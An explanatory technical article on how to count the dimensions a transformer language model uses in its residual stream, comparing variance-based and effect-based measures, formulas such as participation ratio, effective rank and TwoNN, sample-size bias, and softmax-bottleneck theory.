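# Effective dimensionality and unused capacity in the residual stream of transformer language models

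## The residual stream and three meanings of a "used" dimension

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. For each piece of text, the model keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and updates it many times before making a prediction. This vector is the residual stream, and the number of entries in it is the model's width, d. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has a width of 4,096.

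Designers choose the width, d, before training. A larger d adds parameters to almost every weight matrix, since d is the length of one of its sides. Whether a trained model needs all of that width matters to engineers who want smaller models and to researchers who want to know where in the vector to look for meaning. To count the used dimensions, we must first decide what a dimension is and what it means to use one.

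### From token to prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model stores an embedding matrix with one row of d numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the row for the current token becomes the starting value of the residual stream. The value of the stream for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens next. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update of d numbers, and the model adds it to what is already there:

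h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′).

A hidden state at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus the sum of every update so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each of the several heads in an attention block reads and writes through a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Two heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other, and what they write stays until a later block removes it. In this picture, dimensions are a kind of memory, and Elhage and colleagues expected them to be in very high demand. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many internal units (neurons) as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that could have written to the stream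 outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

Each block in a modern model reads a normalised copy of the stream. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the d entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Under either method, doubling every entry of the hidden state leaves the block's input unchanged, so the size of a contribution matters only relative to everything else in the stream. LayerNorm's subtraction also removes anything added equally to all d entries, so blocks in models that use it can read only d − 1 of the stream's d dimensions.

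The relative sizes change with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, an online forum post, reports that the length of the residual vector grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model. Over those layers the length increases nearly fivefold, so a vector written by an early block and left unchanged ends up at about a fifth of its original relative size. The post's preferred explanation is that each block reads only a normalised copy of the stream, which makes it hard to erase earlier information by subtracting the right amount but easy to outweigh it. This growth is common but not universal, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the length falls over part of the depth.

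After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector u for each vocabulary token. Token i's score, or logit, is the dot product uᵢ · h, where h is the normalised hidden state. It is large when h points the same way as uᵢ. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

### Directions and coordinates

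A direction in the stream is a vector v of length one, and the dot product v · h gives the position of a hidden state h along it. Much interpretability research assumes that concepts correspond to such directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as any geometric structure in the hidden states that both predicts a concept and affects behaviour related to it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, this structure is a direction, v · h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of v to h makes the model act as if the concept were more strongly present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have successfully steered models along single directions, but they have also found concepts that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting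 subspaces.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a reason to expect features to be represented as directions. The unembedding is a linear map, and so is the path by which an attention head copies content from one token to another. Whatever such a map extracts must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with a nonlinear network in place of the unembedding. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear classifier trained on the same hidden states reached about 20 percent. In some runs the embeddings formed a circle, and in exactly those runs the linear classifier succeeded too. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it assumes that a linear map can recover the feature. Feed-forward blocks apply a nonlinear function to their input, and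 the argument does not rule out their using information encoded in other ways.

A more basic reason to consider directions is that the individual entries of the vector have no fixed meaning. Suppose we apply a rotation Q, a matrix that turns vectors without stretching them, to the embeddings and to every matrix through which blocks write. We then apply the reverse rotation to every matrix through which blocks read, including the unembedding. Every hidden state now has different entries, but the predictions stay the same because the two rotations cancel at each reading. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved this for models with RMSNorm and showed how to convert LayerNorm models to that form. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the same rotation must be used for the embeddings, all layers and the output.

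Counting non-zero entries is therefore not a valid way to count dimensions. For example, a rotation can turn the hidden state (3, 4) into (5, 0), which reduces the number of non-zero entries from two to one without changing the model's behaviour. No rotation changes the number of independent directions that a set of hidden states occupies, and this is the sense of "dimension" that matters here.

Trained models still do not treat all entries alike. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from the AI company Anthropic, investigates why some coordinates behave unlike random directions. It rules out normalisation and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributes the difference to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its steps separately for each coordinate. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports an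 example in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where coordinate 1,512 stands out in the attention output weights of all 32 layers. These coordinates are still directions, so a count of directions includes them.

### Hidden states as a cloud of points

To see which directions a model's hidden states occupy, researchers run the model on a sample of text, record the hidden state of every token at one layer, and stack these into a matrix with one row per token and d columns. They usually then subtract the average row from every row, because otherwise the leading direction may mostly point from zero towards the average.

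Imagine a stream with only two entries, and plot each token's hidden state as a dot on paper. Suppose the dots form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. Each entry on its own has a variance of 1, and because the entries rise and fall together their covariance is 0.9. The covariance matrix C collects these numbers:

C = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1].

The two entries have the same variance, but the cloud's variance is 1.9 along its long axis and 0.1 across it. The long axis is the first principal component, or PC1, and accounts for 95 percent of the total variance. The short axis is the second. The same procedure applies to 4,096 entries. PC1 is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

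A singular value decomposition of the centred matrix gives the same directions, each with a singular value. Squaring a singular value and dividing by the number of tokens gives the variance along that direction. The spectrum is the list of either the variances or the singular values in descending order, and it looks flatter in singular values. In the two-entry example, the variances differ by a factor of 19 and the singular values by a factor of about 4.4.

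### Variation, decodability and effect on the output

A spectrum records variation, which is how far the hidden states in a sample spread along each direction. It depends on the sample, so hidden states may vary little along a direction for encyclopaedia articles but vary a lot along it for computer code.

Decodability is about whether a direction v carries information about a particular property of the text. To test this, a researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the hidden states' positions along v alone. The property is decodable from v if the probe succeeds on new examples. A failed probe does not show that v is empty, because v may carry information about other properties.

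In the remaining sense, a direction v is used if changing the hidden state along it affects the model's output. To test this, a researcher makes the change, runs the rest of the model, and compares the new predictions with the old. The effect can be delayed. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found that directions with low variance and only weak alignment to the next token's unembedding vector are still necessary for generating text.

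An invented model shows how much the three meanings of "used" can differ. Its residual stream has three entries, a, b and c. It has no normalisation, and its output vocabulary contains only the words "the" and "le". The logit of "the" is 2c, and the logit of "le" is −2c. The sample consists of English sentences, half of them questions.

| Direction | Values in the sample | Share of variance | Reveals whether the sentence is a question | Affects the prediction |
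|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +10 or −10, unrelated to sentence type | 99% | No | No |
| b | +1 for questions, −1 for statements | 1% | Yes | No |
| c | 0.5 everywhere | 0% | No | Yes |

A principal component analysis finds essentially one dimension in use, a, but the model would predict the same words without it. A probe for questions finds b, but no later weight reads it. The prediction depends entirely on c, which marks the language of the text and is constant in the sample because every sentence is in English. The model gives "the" a probability of 88 percent at c = 0.5 and 12 percent at c = −0.5.

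Testing effects on the output can also mislead in the same model. Suppose we replace a question's position along the direction halfway between b and c with a statement's. This lowers both b and c by 1, so c falls to −0.5 and the model switches to French. Replacing the question's whole hidden state with the statement's, however, does not change the output, because c is 0.5 in both. Someone who saw only the first swap could wrongly conclude that the model stores sentence type along this direction and uses it to choose the next word. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this problem, in which the inputs differ along a disconnected direction (here b) but the effect comes from a dormant one (here c). *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits a case from real feed-forward activations, where a swap along one direction cut the gap between two logits by 46.7 percent but swapping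 the block's whole output did not reduce it. The 2023 paper argues that the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

Real models also show milder versions of each disagreement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that a probe used to tell true statements from false ones accounted for between 0.5 and 1 percent of the variance on three tasks, and between 3 and 29 percent on four others. The same kind of information can therefore lie along a low-variance or a high-variance direction, depending on the task. Decodable information also doesn't always determine the output. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74 percent of the trials where the model had just given a wrong one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that category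 relations in Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba, were often decodable along directions that only weakly controlled its word predictions. Two smaller Llama models scored fairly well on both decodability and control.

One formula can combine a direction's variation and its effect on the output. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, approximate the shift in the output distribution after a small change δ to the hidden state as ½ δᵀHδ, where the matrix H records how sensitive the output is to each direction. Deleting a single direction v then shifts the output distribution by roughly the direction's variance multiplied by its sensitivity, (vᵀCv)(vᵀHv), with C here computed without subtracting the mean. A direction is safe to delete when this product is small, which low variance alone does not guarantee.

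It is less clear how unequal the sensitivities are. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, uses the same product and found that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, was approximately uniform across all 768 directions of GPT-2, a small early model. Thrash and colleagues applied changes of equal size in Llama 3.2 3B and found that changes along directions with higher sensitivity under H generally shifted the output more. Their test seems more informative, because an average over tokens can hide large differences at particular tokens and Salfati's held-out sample was small. Sensitivity and variance may also be related. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how strongly feed-forward blocks respond to changes along about 1,000 directions per block, and found stronger responses along directions where the hidden states had higher variance.

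Published counts of used dimensions disagree partly because some researchers count variation and others count effects, but measures of variation also disagree with each other. For models of similar size, some studies report a few dimensions, others about a hundred, and others about 90 percent of the width. Two studies that both summarise variation fall at opposite ends of this range. Guda's count, for the part of the stream closest to the prediction, is at the low end. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the 90 percent figure, which is nearly 3,700 dimensions for a width of 4,096.

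## How effective dimension is calculated, and why the measures disagree

Published counts of effective dimension differ partly because they are calculated with different formulas, which can give very different correct answers for the same data. Suppose hidden states vary along 1,000 perpendicular directions, with a variance of 1,000 along one of them and a variance of 1 along each of the other 999. The participation ratio is about 4. The effective rank is about 63 when computed from the variances and about 927 when computed from the singular values. Covering 90 percent of the variance takes 801 directions.

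Each measure replaces an uneven spectrum with an even one that is equivalent in some respect. Del Giudice (2020), a tutorial with examples from personality psychology, defines effective dimension as the number of perpendicular directions of equal variance that would summarise the structure of the data. The measures agree when the spectrum is even. For example, they all give 4 for data with equal variance in four directions and none in any other. They disagree on uneven spectra because they weight small variances differently.

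In the formulas, λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d are the variances in descending order, and pᵢ is direction i's share of the total variance. In the example, the total is 1,999, so p₁ is 1,000/1,999 and every other share is 1/1,999.

### Measures based on variances

The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 1 / Σpᵢ².

Mechanistic Validity's *E08 — Participation Ratio* traces the participation ratio to a 1970 paper on atomic vibrations in glass. The ratio runs from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to d, when every direction has the same variance. In the example it is 1,999² divided by 1,000,999, or 3.99. The top direction contributes 1,000,000 to the denominator, while the other 999 directions together contribute only 999.

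*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out an advantage of this weighting, which is that one tiny extra variance raises the ordinary rank of a matrix by one but barely changes the participation ratio. The paper also cites a finding from neuroscience that if the participation ratio is k, the top k directions typically hold 70 to 80 percent of the variance, though in the example the top four hold only 50 percent.

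The simplest measure is the top direction's share, p₁, which is also 50 percent here. It does not depend on how the remaining half is spread.

The effective rank on variances uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The top direction contributes 0.35 to the entropy and the other 999 together contribute 3.80, so the effective dimension is exp(4.15), or about 63. Small variances therefore affect this measure much more than they affect the participation ratio.

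All these measures belong to one family, based on Rényi's generalisation of entropy: N_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)). Setting q to 0 counts the non-zero variances, which gives 1,000. As q approaches 1, the formula becomes the effective rank (63). At q = 2 it is the participation ratio (4), and for very large q it approaches 1/p₁ (2). N_q never increases as q rises, so the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank when both are computed from variances. A large gap between the two indicates that there are many weak directions alongside a few strong ones.

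A component count is the smallest k for which p₁ + … + p_k reaches a chosen threshold. In the example, 90 percent of the variance is 1,799.1, so the count is 801, the top direction plus 800 others. A 99 percent threshold gives 981, and a 50 percent threshold gives 1. The result can thus depend more on the threshold than on the data. The names also vary. *DOTResize* (2025), a paper on shrinking the width of models, uses "effective rank" for the 99 percent count.

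Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, introduced a score from 0 (a line) to 1 (equal variance in every direction). They take the list of d variances, rescale it as a vector to length √d, and measure its distance from the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Two further rescalings turn that distance into the score. The algebra simplifies to

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1).

This matches the paper's own numbers. Rudman and colleagues report 1.6105 dimensions in use for a two-dimensional cloud of points with variances 3 and 1, and the participation ratio is 4²/10 = 1.6. IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio expressed as a share of the width, so a low value of one does not independently confirm a low value of the other. The earlier example has an IsoScore of 0.003.

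### Effective rank on singular values

In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli (2007) define the effective rank of any matrix A by dividing each singular value σₖ by the sum of all the singular values, then taking the exponential of the entropy of the results. They prove that the effective rank is between 1 and the ordinary rank, that it equals the ordinary rank only when all non-zero singular values are the same, and that it doesn't change when A is rotated or rescaled.

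Researchers use two versions of effective rank, which differ in the matrix they choose as A. Some use the covariance matrix, whose singular values are the variances, and this gives the effective rank of 63 above. Others use the centred matrix of hidden states, whose singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances. In the example, taking square roots reduces the ratio of the top direction to each of the others from 1,000 to about 32 and its share of the total from 50 percent to 3 percent, so the effective rank rises to 927. The version based on the singular values of the hidden states can never be lower than the version based on variances, because taking square roots evens out the shares.

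Roy and Vetterli interpret the effective rank as the average number of coefficients per vector that we must keep for the error to vanish when we encode a long run of random vectors together. Their derivation takes the σₖ to be the variances of those vectors, so for hidden states it supports calculating effective rank from variances. Wang and colleagues instead used singular values for their figure of 90 percent of the width. That figure is a legitimate summary of how even the spectrum is, but it does not mean that 10 percent of the directions are empty, or that the other 90 percent carry similar amounts of variance. In the example, the effective rank is 93 percent of the width, although one direction holds half of the variance.

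*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports the two versions separately for this reason. It uses the name RankMe for the version computed from singular values without centring, and finds RankMe much less sensitive to a single dominant direction than the version computed from variances.

### Mean cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two hidden states is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers measure anisotropy by averaging it over many random pairs of tokens. Apart from a small correction, the average over all pairs equals the squared length of the mean of the hidden states, with each first scaled to length one. The average therefore depends mainly on how far the mean hidden state is from zero. When the hidden states have similar lengths, it is roughly |m|² / (|m|² + T), where m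 is their mean and T is their total variance.

Rudman and colleagues showed this with Gaussian clouds that had equal variance in every direction. As they moved the mean away from zero, the average cosine similarity approached 1, although the cloud's shape stayed the same. For clouds centred on zero, the average stayed near 0 whatever their shape. Mean cosine similarity therefore measures a shared offset well but is a poor measure of dimension.

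The table shows how two changes to the example affect each measure. In the middle column, the top variance doubles to 2,000. The last column uses the original spectrum, but the cloud has a mean vector of squared length 20,000, perpendicular to the top direction, and we do not subtract this mean.

| Measure | Original | Top variance doubled | Mean left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top direction's share | 50% | 67% | 91% |
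| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Effective rank on variances | 63 | 19 | 2.0 |
| Effective rank on singular values | 927 | 887 | 587 |
| Directions for 90% of variance | 801 | 701 | 1 |
| Directions for 99% of variance | 981 | 971 | 781 |
| IsoScore (always subtracts the mean) | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

### The two-nearest-neighbour estimate

Every spectral measure describes linear directions. Points on a circle vary equally along two of them, so their participation ratio is 2. Intrinsic dimension, by contrast, is the number of coordinates needed to locate each point, which is 1 for a circle because the angle is enough. Facco and colleagues introduced TwoNN, the usual estimator of intrinsic dimension for hidden states, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018).

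TwoNN uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. Suppose the points lie on a surface of dimension m and have a roughly constant density near each point. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The volume of a ball grows as the m-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/μ is μ to the power −m. This gives the distribution of the ratio between the two distances:

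P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−m).

To find m, a researcher calculates the ratio for every point and sorts the results. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) describes the next step, which is to plot minus the logarithm of the fraction of points above each ratio against the logarithm of the ratio. The slope is m. A shortcut uses only the median ratio: m = ln 2 / ln(median). A median of 1.07 gives a dimension of about 10.

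TwoNN assumes that density is roughly constant only out to each point's second neighbour, so it tolerates uneven sampling. Shifting the whole cloud doesn't affect the estimate, because the distances between points stay the same. The relative size of the variances also barely affects it. Rudman and colleagues applied a related neighbour-based estimator to two-dimensional clouds with variance ratios of 1 to 1, 3 to 1 and 75 to 1, and it gave 2.0 for all of them.

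TwoNN is weak in high dimensions. At m = 1,000 the median ratio would be 1.0007, and no practical sample contains neighbours close enough to show it. Our example has a true intrinsic dimension of 1,000, because every direction has some variance, but TwoNN would return a much lower number. Facco and colleagues tested the method on uneven and curved data only up to dimension 20.

Noise has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. Small random errors spread the points in every direction, and these errors dominate at short distances. In a simulation by Chun and colleagues, TwoNN considerably overestimated the known dimension of noisy data. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) uses ratios of distances to farther neighbours, which resist noise better and show how the estimate changes with distance. An intrinsic dimension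 therefore holds for a particular distance scale.

The participation ratio can be lower than the TwoNN estimate without contradiction. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, found participation ratios below their TwoNN estimates. They declined to interpret the participation ratio and relied on the 99 percent count, because a surface cannot have more dimensions than the flat space containing it. That limit applies to the number of directions with any variance at all, and the participation ratio can be far smaller than that number, as the 4 in our example shows.

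### Sample size

Centring n hidden states makes them sum to zero, so the last one can be computed from the others and the matrix has rank at most n − 1. With 200 samples, every spectral measure of dimension is therefore below 200, even in a model with a width of 4,096.

The participation ratio runs into trouble well before that limit. Its denominator, the sum of squared variances, equals the sum of the squares of all d² entries of the covariance matrix. For an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud with variance 1 in every direction, the true matrix has d ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the participation ratio is d²/d = d. In a sample of n points, each zero becomes a small random number whose square averages 1/n. There are nearly d² of them, and together they add about d²/n to the denominator:

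PR ≈ d² / (d + d²/n) = nd / (n + d).

For n = 200 samples and d = 4,096 dimensions, this gives 191, although the data vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions. With as many samples as dimensions, the estimate is 2,048, half the true value. With ten samples per dimension, it is 3,724, still 9 percent too low.

Chun and colleagues derived a more general rule. When every coordinate of the hidden state is available, it reduces to

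1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/n + 1/PR(true).

The rule assumes centred data, samples of similar length and large values of n and PR. Under this rule, n needs to be large relative to the true participation ratio, not the width. Two hundred samples are enough to show that a participation ratio is near 4, since the estimate would be about 3.9. The same number can barely distinguish a ratio of 2,000 from one of 4,000, because the estimates would be 182 and 190.

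The bias also shrinks the differences between layers. With 48 samples, layers whose true values are 50 and 500 would measure 24 and 44. Inverting the rule to estimate the true value helps only when the measured value is well below the number of samples. With 200 samples, a measured 190 implies a true value of 3,800, and a measured 191 implies about 4,240.

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by changing which samples are combined. The numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are averages over combinations of samples, and the bias comes from combinations in which the same sample appears twice, so their estimator leaves these out. On simulated data with 50 true dimensions, it gave the correct number. They also applied it to Llama 3, using the final token of up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate still showed roughly where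 dimension rose and fell across the layers, but it was much too low throughout. The corrected estimate was insensitive to the number of sentences.

IsoScore has the same bias because it is a rescaled participation ratio. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) drew small samples from a 768-dimensional Gaussian whose true score was 0.86. The ordinary score was far too low when a sample did not have many more points than dimensions. For 700 points, the rule above predicts a score of about 0.44. To correct this, they blend the small sample's covariance matrix with one from a much larger sample, here 75,000 points.

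Measures that give more weight to small variances need more data. With 200 samples from our example, the participation ratio would be close to its true value of 4, but the effective rank on singular values could not exceed 199, when its true value is 927. Wang and colleagues used 10 million hidden states per measurement. They measured the effective rank of an attention block's output in Llama-3.1-8B five times, using different tokens each time, and got an average of 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4. With that many samples, sampling error is negligible compared with the effects of other choices.

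The number of tokens can overstate the effective sample size. Wang and colleagues note that hidden states from the same document are often highly correlated, so a million tokens from a hundred documents carry less information than a million tokens from a hundred thousand documents.

Mean cosine similarity needs far fewer samples. The average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03, so a large difference between studies is more likely to come from the choice of tokens or layers than from sampling noise. Rudman and colleagues instead suggested sampling noise as the reason they found lower similarities than earlier studies, some of which used as few as 1,000 pairs.

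### Preparing the hidden states

Whether to subtract the mean depends on what is being studied. A study of variation should subtract it, because it does not distinguish one token from another. But the mean is still part of the next block's input, and it can be large. In GPT-2, Rudman and colleagues found that its entries ranged from −32 to 198. As the table shows, leaving the mean in can reduce the 90 percent count from 801 to 1.

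Some researchers also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which replaces covariances with correlations. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* avoids this because the rescaling erases differences in variance between coordinates, which are part of what the measure should capture. Rescaling also makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates, so a rotation that leaves the model's predictions unchanged can change the result.

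The first token of a text is best treated separately because it often has massive activations, which can make its hidden state hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the top direction's share of the total squared length when the mean is not subtracted. The share is at least M/(M + R), where M is the squared length of the first hidden state and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. In a text of 1,000 tokens whose first hidden state is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, one direction must hold at least 99.9 percent of the total. Every measure based on variances is then close to 1, however varied the other 999 hidden states are. Subtracting the mean does not solve this, because it hardly shortens a rare extreme value.

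Dropping the first token usually removes most of the effect, as does filtering hidden states by length. Wang and colleagues, for example, discarded those whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. They describe such outliers as extremely rare, but a few can determine the result when it is calculated from a spectrum of variances.

Another solution is to scale every hidden state to the same length before measuring. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* reports that this raised the effective rank on variances from 1.06 to 309 at an intermediate layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with a width of 1,024. The lower figure is correct for the stream as the model stores it, while the higher one is closer to what the next block receives, since each block takes a normalised copy as input. The model's own normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which changes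 the spectrum again, so the higher figure is still not exact.

### Choosing the texts and tokens

A spectrum calculated from a single text measures only variation within that text, while one calculated from a large collection also includes variation between texts. When tokens from many texts are pooled, the covariance matrix is the average covariance within texts plus the covariance of the texts' mean hidden states. Anything constant within a text but different between texts, such as its language, appears only in the second term. The effective dimension calculated from a single text also can't exceed its number of tokens minus one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues calculated the spectrum separately for each of about 7,500 maths problems and averaged the results, so their figures measure variation within short texts on one subject.

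Using only the last token of each text has the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues chose it because it is the only token whose hidden state can depend on the whole text, and Chun and colleagues chose it because their sentences differed in length. It also avoids correlated samples from one document. But the sample then has only one hidden state per text, so all the variation is between texts. Token identity can add a great deal to the spectrum when all tokens are sampled, but it adds nothing here if every text ends with a full stop.

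A narrow set of prompts lowers the dimension count regardless of the model's capacity. Fifty distinct prompts give at most 49 dimensions at the last token, however often we repeat them. Lee and colleagues exploited this dependence by building sentences from a template with 12 open slots and 50 possible words for each. They then tied neighbouring slots together so that choosing one word fixed the next. Tying the slots in pairs left only six free choices per sentence without changing how often each word appeared.

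The measured dimension also depends on the kind of natural text used. Wang and colleagues applied the same formula to the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and report an effective rank of 2,000 on computer code and 3,140 on Chinese text. A count from one kind of text is therefore a lower limit on the number of directions the model can use, and it does not show whether other texts would use the remaining ones.

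It also matters whether a study gives a number of dimensions or a share of the width. *When Less is More* (2026) measured the effective rank of vectors into which language models had compressed longer texts. The rank rose from 975 in the smallest Llama-3.2 model to 1,194 in the largest, while the width rose from 2,048 to 8,192. The larger model used more dimensions but a smaller share of its width, 15 percent compared with 48 percent.

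### What a comparable report must state

The choices in four of these studies differ on almost every point:

| Study | Measure | Mean subtracted | Hidden states in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Effective rank on singular values | Yes | 10 million tokens from many texts, without extreme lengths |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Entropy of squared singular values; top direction's share | No | All tokens of one text, including the first |
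| Lee and colleagues | TwoNN; 99 percent count | Yes, as part of the principal component analysis | Last tokens of 10,000 short sequences |
| Chun and colleagues | Participation ratio with bias correction | Yes | Last tokens of up to 483 sentences per language |

A reader cannot convert one of these results into another, because very different spectra can have the same participation ratio or effective rank. For results to be comparable, a report of effective dimension has to include the formula and whether it uses variances or singular values. It also has to identify the model, its width, the layer, and whether the vectors are the residual stream itself or the update from one block. It should describe any centring, rescaling or removal of outliers, and how the first token was treated. It should also include the number of texts and tokens in the sample, the kind of text, and the positions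 of the tokens within it. Repeating the calculation on half the data would show whether the sample was large enough.

Publishing the whole spectrum would help most. It is only d numbers per layer, and anyone can use it to calculate the participation ratio, both effective ranks and a component count at any threshold.

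## What theory predicts about the dimensions a model needs

A model's width limits its predictions in two ways. The unembedding can produce only certain combinations of logits, and a hidden state can hold only a limited number of active features before they interfere with each other. Theorists have worked out both limits in some detail, but neither implies that a model that needs all its dimensions will have a flat spectrum.

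### The softmax bottleneck

For N contexts (the texts a model has read so far) and a vocabulary of V tokens, the logits form a matrix L with one row per context and one column per token. Each logit is the dot product of a d-dimensional hidden state and an unembedding vector, so L is the product of an N × d matrix and a d × V matrix. Its rank is therefore at most d, however many contexts we include. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row. This can add only one new direction, the vector of all ones, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1.

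Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that if the true log-probabilities of a language form a matrix of rank greater than d + 1, a model of width d must get the next-word probabilities wrong in at least one context. For example, suppose a model has width 1 and unembedding values of −1, 0 and 1 for "cold", "warm" and "hot". A positive hidden state makes "hot" most likely and a negative one makes "cold" most likely, so "warm" can never be the single most likely word.

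Yang and colleagues hypothesised that natural language has a very high rank because the next word depends on context in many ways. For example, "Korea" often follows "north" in political news but rarely in a textbook on American history. To test the idea, they built an output layer that averages several softmax distributions, which removes the limit on rank. They used recurrent networks, the main type of language model before transformers, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The log-probabilities of the ordinary model had a rank of 400, equal to its width, and those of the new model had a rank of 9,981. Going from 3 softmaxes to 15 lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, from 58.6 to 56.0. The mixture did not improve predictions of single characters, where the vocabulary is too small for the limit to matter. Similar designs continue to appear, such as *onóna* (2026), which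 combines two softmax distributions from two vocabulary tables.

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) applied the argument to transformers. They found that the smaller models in EleutherAI's open Pythia family got worse at predicting text late in training. To test whether width could be responsible, they froze several larger models and trained new unembeddings of restricted rank on the hidden states. Performance dropped noticeably when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also built a matrix of next-token probabilities from five-token sequences in real text. A low-rank approximation of this matrix needed 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions before its error became negligible.

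That last figure is weak evidence of the width a model needs, because the width limits the rank of the logits but not the rank of the probabilities. Suppose the width is 2 and the V unembedding vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. A hidden state pointing in the direction of one of them gives that token the highest logit, and lengthening the hidden state raises the token's probability from 1/V to as close to 1 as we like. If each token has one such context, the matrix of probabilities is close to the identity and has rank V, although the logits have rank 2. Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in any context its correct probability, to any precision.

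Contexts with several likely continuations need more dimensions. On the circle, a hidden state halfway between two neighbouring tokens makes them tie for most likely, but no hidden state can do this for two tokens on opposite sides. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) showed that a model needs a width of at least 2k to represent every even split of probability over k tokens. With a suitable arrangement of the unembedding vectors, a width of 4 lets any two tokens tie for most likely, and a width of 4,096 lets any 2,048 tokens do so. This assumes that the earlier layers produce exactly the right hidden state. For hidden states that are slightly off, the paper proves that a width proportional to k times a factor that grows with the logarithm of V/k is enough. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*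 (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) similarly found that even a random unembedding can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens.

These results make it doubtful that the bottleneck causes many errors in practice. Izzo (2026) tested this on real text in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from Pythia's training data, counted which tokens followed each one, and fitted logits of rank 2,560 to the resulting distributions. The fit used no transformer, so each context could have whatever hidden state suited it best. It came far closer to the true distributions than even the largest Pythia models did, so a width of 2,560 was not what limited these models on those contexts. But training involved some 300 billion predictions, and Izzo leaves open whether a low-rank fit would still work on a much larger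 sample. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that the logits of a range of modern trained models are themselves close to low-rank.

### Width and the speed of learning

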